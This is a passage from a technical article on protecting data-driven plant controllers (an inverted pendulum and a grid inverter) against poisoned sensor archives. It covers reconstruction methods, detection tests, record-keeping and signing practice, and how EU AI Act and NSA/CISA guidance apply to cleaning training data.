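Here ζ(k) contains the actions and protected readings from the last T_p time steps. If T_p is at least the number of state variables, these values determine the plant's state, which determines every other reading, so such a matrix F exists. For example, if a cart's position was 1.00 m and then 1.05 m a tenth of a second later, its velocity was about 0.5 m/s.

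The controller calculates F from the live data as

F = Y_U · Z†

where the columns of Z are the vectors ζ from successive steps, and Y_U contains the matching live readings of the unprotected outputs. The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution. The live actions have to vary enough to determine F, which is the purpose of the random signal. With m inputs, this happens with probability 1 by step 2(m + 1)·T_p − 1.

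The same F must hold for the stored data, because the same plant produced them. Applying it to the stored actions and protected readings gives the values that the unprotected sensors should have recorded:

ŷ_U(k) = F·z(k)

where z(k) is the stored counterpart of ζ(k). Only the first T_p samples cannot be reconstructed, because they have too little history before them. The difference between the stored and reconstructed values then reveals which readings someone altered, and by how much. This does not contradict the first proposition, because the live measurements are evidence from outside the file.

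From then on, the controller uses the reconstructed dataset with all outputs and all limits. Shinohara and colleagues prove that it performs as well as predictive control with a perfect model, provided that the stored actions varied enough and that the optimisation problem has a solution at the switch and at every later step. They assume the second condition and do not prove it.

An earlier paper, *Secure Data Reconstruction* (2025), recovers the true trajectory directly from data if at most k channels are compromised and the engineer knows the number of inputs and the order of the system. However, it needs a clean historical dataset, which the owner of a suspect archive lacks.

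Reconstruction has a clear advantage over deletion for rare operating conditions. Deleting a suspect event loses all its measurements, whereas reconstruction keeps the protected ones and recalculates the others. F calculates a value from what the plant was doing at the time, unlike the gap-filling that Liang used on meter data, which inserts the last valid value or a typical one.

But the calculation is right only if F also holds during the rare event. Suppose the flow out of a tank is 2 units per bar of pressure until a relief valve opens at 6 bar and adds 10 units. At 7 bar, the true flow is 24. If the live data never went above 6 bar, F gives 14, and the correction replaces a genuine reading with a false one. So the engineer should keep the original records and examine any large difference before accepting the new value, just as with quarantined samples.

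### The pendulum test

Shinohara and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, using a linearized model. The controller pushes the cart with a force of up to 5 N and updates the force every 0.1 seconds. Three sensors measure the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's velocity. The offline data consist of 120 samples that cover 12 seconds. The position and angle records were protected, and the researchers altered the velocity record throughout.

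Each of three controllers ran 20 trials, with the cart starting at a random position between −1 and 1 m. All three used the last 10 steps and planned 20 steps ahead. The first was regularized DeePC, a standard version designed to tolerate noise. It used all the data, including the poisoned velocities, and became unstable in all 20 trials.

The second controller used only the protected data. It followed its targets well but exceeded the velocity limit of 1 m/s at around 5 and 15 seconds, because its calculations did not include velocity. Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the same limit at the start, but after the switch it stayed within every limit and followed its targets.

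With one input and T_p = 10, the formula above gives a latest switch time of about 4 seconds after the start. The switch happened at the same time in all 20 trials. By then the controller could reconstruct 110 of the 120 velocity readings. A system that followed the design principle would have protected the velocity records, because velocity has a hard limit, and the early violation would not have occurred.

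In simulation, the method works as the theorem predicts, but applying it to a real cart would be much harder. The random force was at most 0.0001 N, which changes the cart's speed by about 0.00002 m/s in one step. Noise in an ordinary sensor would probably hide so small a change. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that F cannot generally be recovered exactly from noisy data, and leave that problem for later work. They also did not test an ordinary filter or a robust loss, so the results do not show how much the method improves on simpler defences.

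### Where the method stops working

The method requires a linear plant whose state can be determined from the protected outputs, and clean measurements during operation. The last condition is the hardest to accept in practice, because an attacker who can edit an archive might also have access to the live sensors. The controller would then learn a false F and use it to alter genuine records. Other researchers have developed data-driven controllers for attacks during operation, but those do not deal with poisoned archives. Shinohara and colleagues call handling both an important topic for future work.

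Before the switch, the controller does not enforce limits on unprotected outputs, so the plant needs a separate safety layer if a single violation could damage it. A fixed layer like the one in the hotel system would work, if its limits do not come from the suspect data.

The inverter in the running example violates another condition, that the control actions can influence the plant's entire state. On a strong grid, the inverter can hardly move v_d. Sags originate outside the inverter, so F cannot predict a sag's first sample from the inverter's earlier currents and actions. An engineer could instead calculate v_d from the filter equation and the change in current at that moment, but this requires knowing part of the plant's physics, and the propositions assume that the engineer knows none.

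That knowledge also weakens the impossibility result. If the stored actions are protected, the residual from the control law can expose an altered v_d. Engineers who know their equipment are often in a better position than the first proposition assumes.

### Ordinary faults and weaker attackers

Accidental faults rarely produce data that another plausible plant could have generated. A logger that writes zero for a few milliseconds, for example, records a jump that almost no real plant could make. Liang's checks found nearly all such errors in building data, so the checks are still worth using despite the propositions.

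Calibration errors can be impossible to detect from the data alone, even without an attacker. If a sensor reads 5% high throughout the recording, the data looks like an accurate recording from a plant with a slightly more sensitive sensor. The error may be harmless while the same sensor is in use, because the live readings have the same error. It becomes a problem when someone replaces the sensor after the recording.

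The weight given to the worst case should also depend on the size of the possible losses. Suppose a controller trained on all the data has a loss of 10 if the data is clean and 1,000 if it is poisoned, while a controller trained only on protected data has a loss of 15 either way. The second controller is better in the worst case, but it is better on average only if the probability of poisoning is above about 0.5%. A building's owner might reasonably train on all the data, while the operator of a gas plant might not, because the larger loss could be an explosion.

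Robust methods have guarantees against attackers with limited access. In *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, Kanakeri and Mitra (2025) assume that there are many independent recordings of the same linear plant and that an attacker may have altered a small fraction of them in any way. They divide the recordings into groups, fit a model to each group by least squares, and take the geometric median of the models, which extends the ordinary median to more than one dimension.

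If five groups give estimates of 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and −3, the average is −0.2 but the median is 0.50, so one bad group hardly affects the median. The method works because most of the recordings contain no altered readings, whereas in Shinohara and colleagues' setting an attacker can alter every reading from a sensor. Like the error-based filters described earlier, the method needs the bad data to be a minority.

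Some other guarantees cover attacks that physically disturb the plant and are recorded accurately, which is a different problem from poisoned files. Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks*, apply the L1 fit described earlier to a linear model and show that the remaining error shrinks exponentially as the chosen model order k grows. Their result requires the probability of an attack at each step to be below 1/(4k − 2), or about 5.6% for k = 5. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) proves exact recovery for attack probabilities of up to 50%. In both papers, a natural disaster that hits a power system would count as an attack, and a controller may need the records of it.

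Attackers may also lose access at times, such as during maintenance or a software update. *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) shows that one long enough stretch of clean data makes detection possible, even if every sensor's data are false the rest of the time. The engineer does not need to know where the clean stretch is, but the plant's inputs must be known and include a small random signal.

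The test slides a window along the file, arranges the readings and actions inside it as a matrix, and calculates the matrix's rank, the number of independent patterns it contains. For a plant like the pendulum, with one input, three sensors and four state variables, a 20 × 20 matrix has rank 9 wherever the data are clean. The rank rises to 10 as soon as the window includes the first altered reading after a clean stretch. The clean stretch must last at least 24 samples, or 2.4 seconds at the pendulum's sampling rate. A second procedure identifies the altered sensors by checking every combination of sensors. There are 8 combinations for three sensors but about a million for twenty.

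The rank can stay constant even when the data are poisoned, because the file may contain no clean stretch that is long enough. The theory also assumes an unchanging linear plant with no outside disturbances, so on a real plant the rank can change without tampering. On the inverter, a genuine voltage sag or m_d reaching its upper limit could change the rank just as an attack would.

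## Records, approval and legal duties for cleaned data

Secure DeePC works only if part of the stored data is out of an attacker's reach. Whether a plant has such data depends on what its operator did before anyone suspected a problem with the archive. Good records let someone check a removal years later and undo it if the samples turn out to be genuine. From December 2027, EU law will require some of this evidence for certain controllers, but much of the other official guidance is voluntary.

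### What to keep

The operator should keep the original file unchanged and have the cleaning program write its result to a new one. The inverter's seven seconds of records take up only about 45 MB if each sample holds eight numbers of eight bytes. Recording at that rate all day would produce about 550 GB. An operator who cannot store that much should at least keep everything that went into a training run and the records from the minutes around each fault.

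The file also needs metadata, such as the units, the sensor's scaling and the network layout when the data was recorded. If a software update switches the logger from volts to per unit and nobody notes the change, every later reading will look corrupted.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one digit in the file changes the code, so a stored hash reveals later changes unless someone replaces the hash too. A digital signature prevents undetected replacement because anyone can check it but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. It also recommends a ledger that accepts new entries but no edits to old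 ones.

Signing should start as close to the sensor as possible, because a signature added on arrival is no evidence of what happened to the data on the way. Signing each of the inverter's 100,000 samples a second would be impractical, but the logger could sign one block every tenth of a second. Each block's hash can also cover the hash before it:

h_k = H(block_k, h_{k−1})

H is the hash function. If someone deletes or reorders blocks, the hashes no longer match from that point on. The control-law check depends on the order of the blocks.

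A valid signature shows that a reading has not changed since the logger signed it, but not that the reading is true. False readings from the faulty voltage transformer at Loeches would still have had valid signatures.

The removal log should record the filter's version, its rule and thresholds, and the position and operating condition of every removed sample. Anyone with the log and the original file can rebuild the cleaned file and compare its hash with that of the file used for training. A mismatch means the log is incomplete or someone changed one of the files.

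Someone other than the person who chose the threshold should approve the removal and sign the log. The operator needs the previous network's weights and training settings as well as the deleted samples, because restoring the samples does not repair a controller already trained without them.

The agencies advise operators to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and say that "suspicious data should not be stored". Taken literally, this conflicts with keeping the original data and would destroy the evidence needed to correct a mistaken removal. It makes more sense to quarantine suspect records outside the training database.

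### One batch from arrival to release

Suppose a new seven-second recording contains 5,000 altered voltages, scattered at random, and one genuine 50% sag lasting 50 ms. When the recording arrives, the operator's system checks the signatures and hash chain, then stores the file where nobody can overwrite it. These checks will not detect the alterations if the attacker made them before the logger signed the data.

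The engineer has already set aside separate test recordings. The next step is to sort the new samples by operating condition and flag those whose recorded m_d is too far from a network's prediction. With the error levels assumed earlier for separate thresholds, the removal log would show roughly these counts:

| Operating condition | Samples received | Removed with one threshold (0.01) | Removed with separate thresholds (0.006 and 0.06) |
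|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 695,001 | 4,000 (0.6%) | 6,300 (0.9%) |
| 50% sag | 5,000 | 3,100 (62%) | 14 (0.3%) |

Both versions remove about 1% of the file, so the approver can see the problem with the first version only in the breakdown. The approver should reject that version and send the sag for expert review. If relay records and the measured currents confirm that the sag was real, the engineer can use the second version. Nearly 600 altered samples will remain in the file, but the log cannot list them because nobody at the plant knows which samples they are.

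Just before training, the system verifies the stored data again. If this check fails, the NSA guidance says to abort the training run and audit the database. If it passes, the engineer trains the new network and the comparison networks, which are used to separate the filter's effect from the effect of having less data.

Before release, the new controller must pass a simulated voltage sag. The grid voltage falls from 1 to 0.5 p.u. while the controller runs the inverter, and the engineer compares its response with that of the installed controller. The limits must be set before the test. For example, m_d must fall by about 0.54, and the peak current may exceed the old controller's by no more than 1 A. A network trained on data that no longer included the sag would break both limits, and the operator must not release it, however well it fits the records.

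The engineer repeats the test for voltage sags of other depths and durations. If the controller fails one, the engineer checks the removal log first, because it shows how many samples of that condition the filter removed.

When every test has passed, the approver signs a release record containing the hashes of the original file, the removal log, the cleaned file, the network's weights and the test report. EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for* points out that a test report is not evidence unless it names the version tested.

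A system that retrains every night, like the hotel's, cannot wait for someone to approve each new controller at 2 a.m. But the agencies want verification and validation whenever new data enters a model, so the operator would have to automate the tests. An engineer could approve the filter and the test limits in advance, and the system would keep the previous night's controller if any test failed.

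### Representative and free of errors

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its data requirements cover only systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose.

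Cleaning can help meet one of these demands while making others harder to meet. The single threshold in the example removes about 4,000 false voltages, which brings the file closer to error-free. It also removes most of the file's only voltage sag, which makes the file less complete and less representative of the conditions the inverter must handle.

Article 10 requires the data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so an engineer can reasonably argue for leaving some altered samples in the file if removing them would also remove the sag. The Commission's summary of the article omits this qualification, but the summary isn't legally binding. Article 10 sets no maximum rate of false removal, so the operator has to choose one and justify it.

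Cleaning is also one of the steps for which Article 10 requires proper data governance. The developer must state what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and identify any gaps that would prevent compliance and how to address them. An archive with only one sag probably has such a gap. Several datasets can meet the quality criteria in combination, so an engineer can apparently leave the recorded data unchanged and add a separate set of simulated sags.

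The data must also suit the place where the system will operate. An engineer who cleaned Spanish records using Portugal's lower voltage limit might therefore not meet this requirement.

The removal log would supply much of the documentation that Annex IV of the Act requires. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, this covers the data's origin, the cleaning procedures and the versions used. The Act places the duty on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. VDE wrongly assigns the duty to deployers, the organisations that use a system. A grid operator that trains a controller for its own use is therefore both provider and deployer.

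### Which controllers the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It is often hard to say whether a learned controller is a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to a recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, a system meant only for performance optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function.

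The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower, requiring a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Under the guidelines, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The rule also applies only if an EU member state has formally identified the organisation using the system as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, calls this a narrow gateway.

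Most of the controllers described so far would probably fall outside this category. The hotel system serves individual buildings, while the heating entry covers district heating and cooling. A European plant like the one at Fadhili could belong to a critical entity, because gas treatment is on the list. But agents that save steam and amine optimise the process, and the plant has separate safety functions. The inverter's controller makes currents follow their references, and other equipment normally protects against excessive current. A controller meant to keep a grid's frequency within safe limits is much more likely to count as a safety component.

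The draft does not make clear whether grid controllers are high-risk, because none of its electricity examples is a controller that acts on the grid by itself. The closest comparison is a system that adjusts traffic lights, which counts as a safety component. The anomaly detection examples are also hard to reconcile, because a detector that supports decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one whose findings an operator checks before acting is not.

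An operator who relies only on the Commission's draft guidelines is taking a legal risk. The Commission published them in May, before the new definition became law, and its *Critical Infrastructure* page still describes them as a draft. The second half of the definition could be the bigger problem, because the recital's exclusions concern only the first half, and a controller designed purely for efficiency might still endanger people or property if it failed.

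Critical entities do not have to disclose their status to suppliers. According to the draft, they can instead require compliance with the Act in their purchase contracts. A buyer could ask for the removal log in the same way, whether or not the law applies.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products covered by certain EU product laws. The delays give standards bodies and national authorities more time to prepare.

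Systems already in use by the relevant date get a grace period that covers the whole type and model. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one inverter with a given controller before December 2027, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. For systems used by public authorities, McCann FitzGerald gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

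The recital on the grace period does not specify whether retraining on cleaned data is a significant design change. If it is, a manufacturer that discovers poisoned records has a reason to leave the old controller unchanged, because correcting it would make it subject to the full requirements. A regulator could avoid this by stating that removing corrupted samples does not end the exemption if the new controller passes the same tests as the old one.

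### Poisoning under Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EU AI Regulation Decoded explains that high-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their behaviour, and that the article lists data poisoning among the attacks developers must address where appropriate. The article does not prescribe a filter, and no filter can certify a file from its contents alone, so signatures and controlled access to the archive are at least as relevant to this duty as a filter's detection rate.

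*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that training data can cause unwanted changes in a model's output with or without an attacker. An operator who cannot tell whether a logger failed or someone edited the file therefore still has to address the problem under Article 15.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets those rules also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covers only secure software updates, for example, would not show that anyone had protected the training data.

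### What official advice says about filtering

The NSA guidance is advisory. CISA's accompanying announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages critical infrastructure owners and operators to review it. An operator can make parts of the guidance binding on a supplier by contract.

The agencies recommend using anomaly detection to find and remove malicious or suspicious samples before training, and filtering, sampling and normalising the data before every training run. They also ask for representative data, but do not explain what to do when a genuine sample is a statistical outlier. CISA's later principles for operational technology, which are also advisory, come closer to addressing this by warning about safety-related edge cases.

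The agencies also suggest adding clean data, including slightly altered copies of existing samples, so that a small number of poisoned samples have less influence. For the inverter, adding copies of normal records would also reduce the influence of the sag records, so an engineer who uses this method should add samples separately for each operating condition.

Their advice on telling an attack from gradual change needs the most care in a power system. They consider slow changes more likely to be data drift, where conditions have moved away from those in the training data, and large, abrupt changes more likely to be an attack. Following that rule can lead an operator to mistake a genuine voltage sag for an attack and slow tampering for drift.

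The agencies are more cautious about the large models that other developers build on, which often learn from web data. They call filtering that data an active research area and say that prescribing precise methods is impractical. The same caution is appropriate for plant data. A supplier who claims to have cleaned an archive should provide test results showing how many genuine samples the filter removed in each operating condition.
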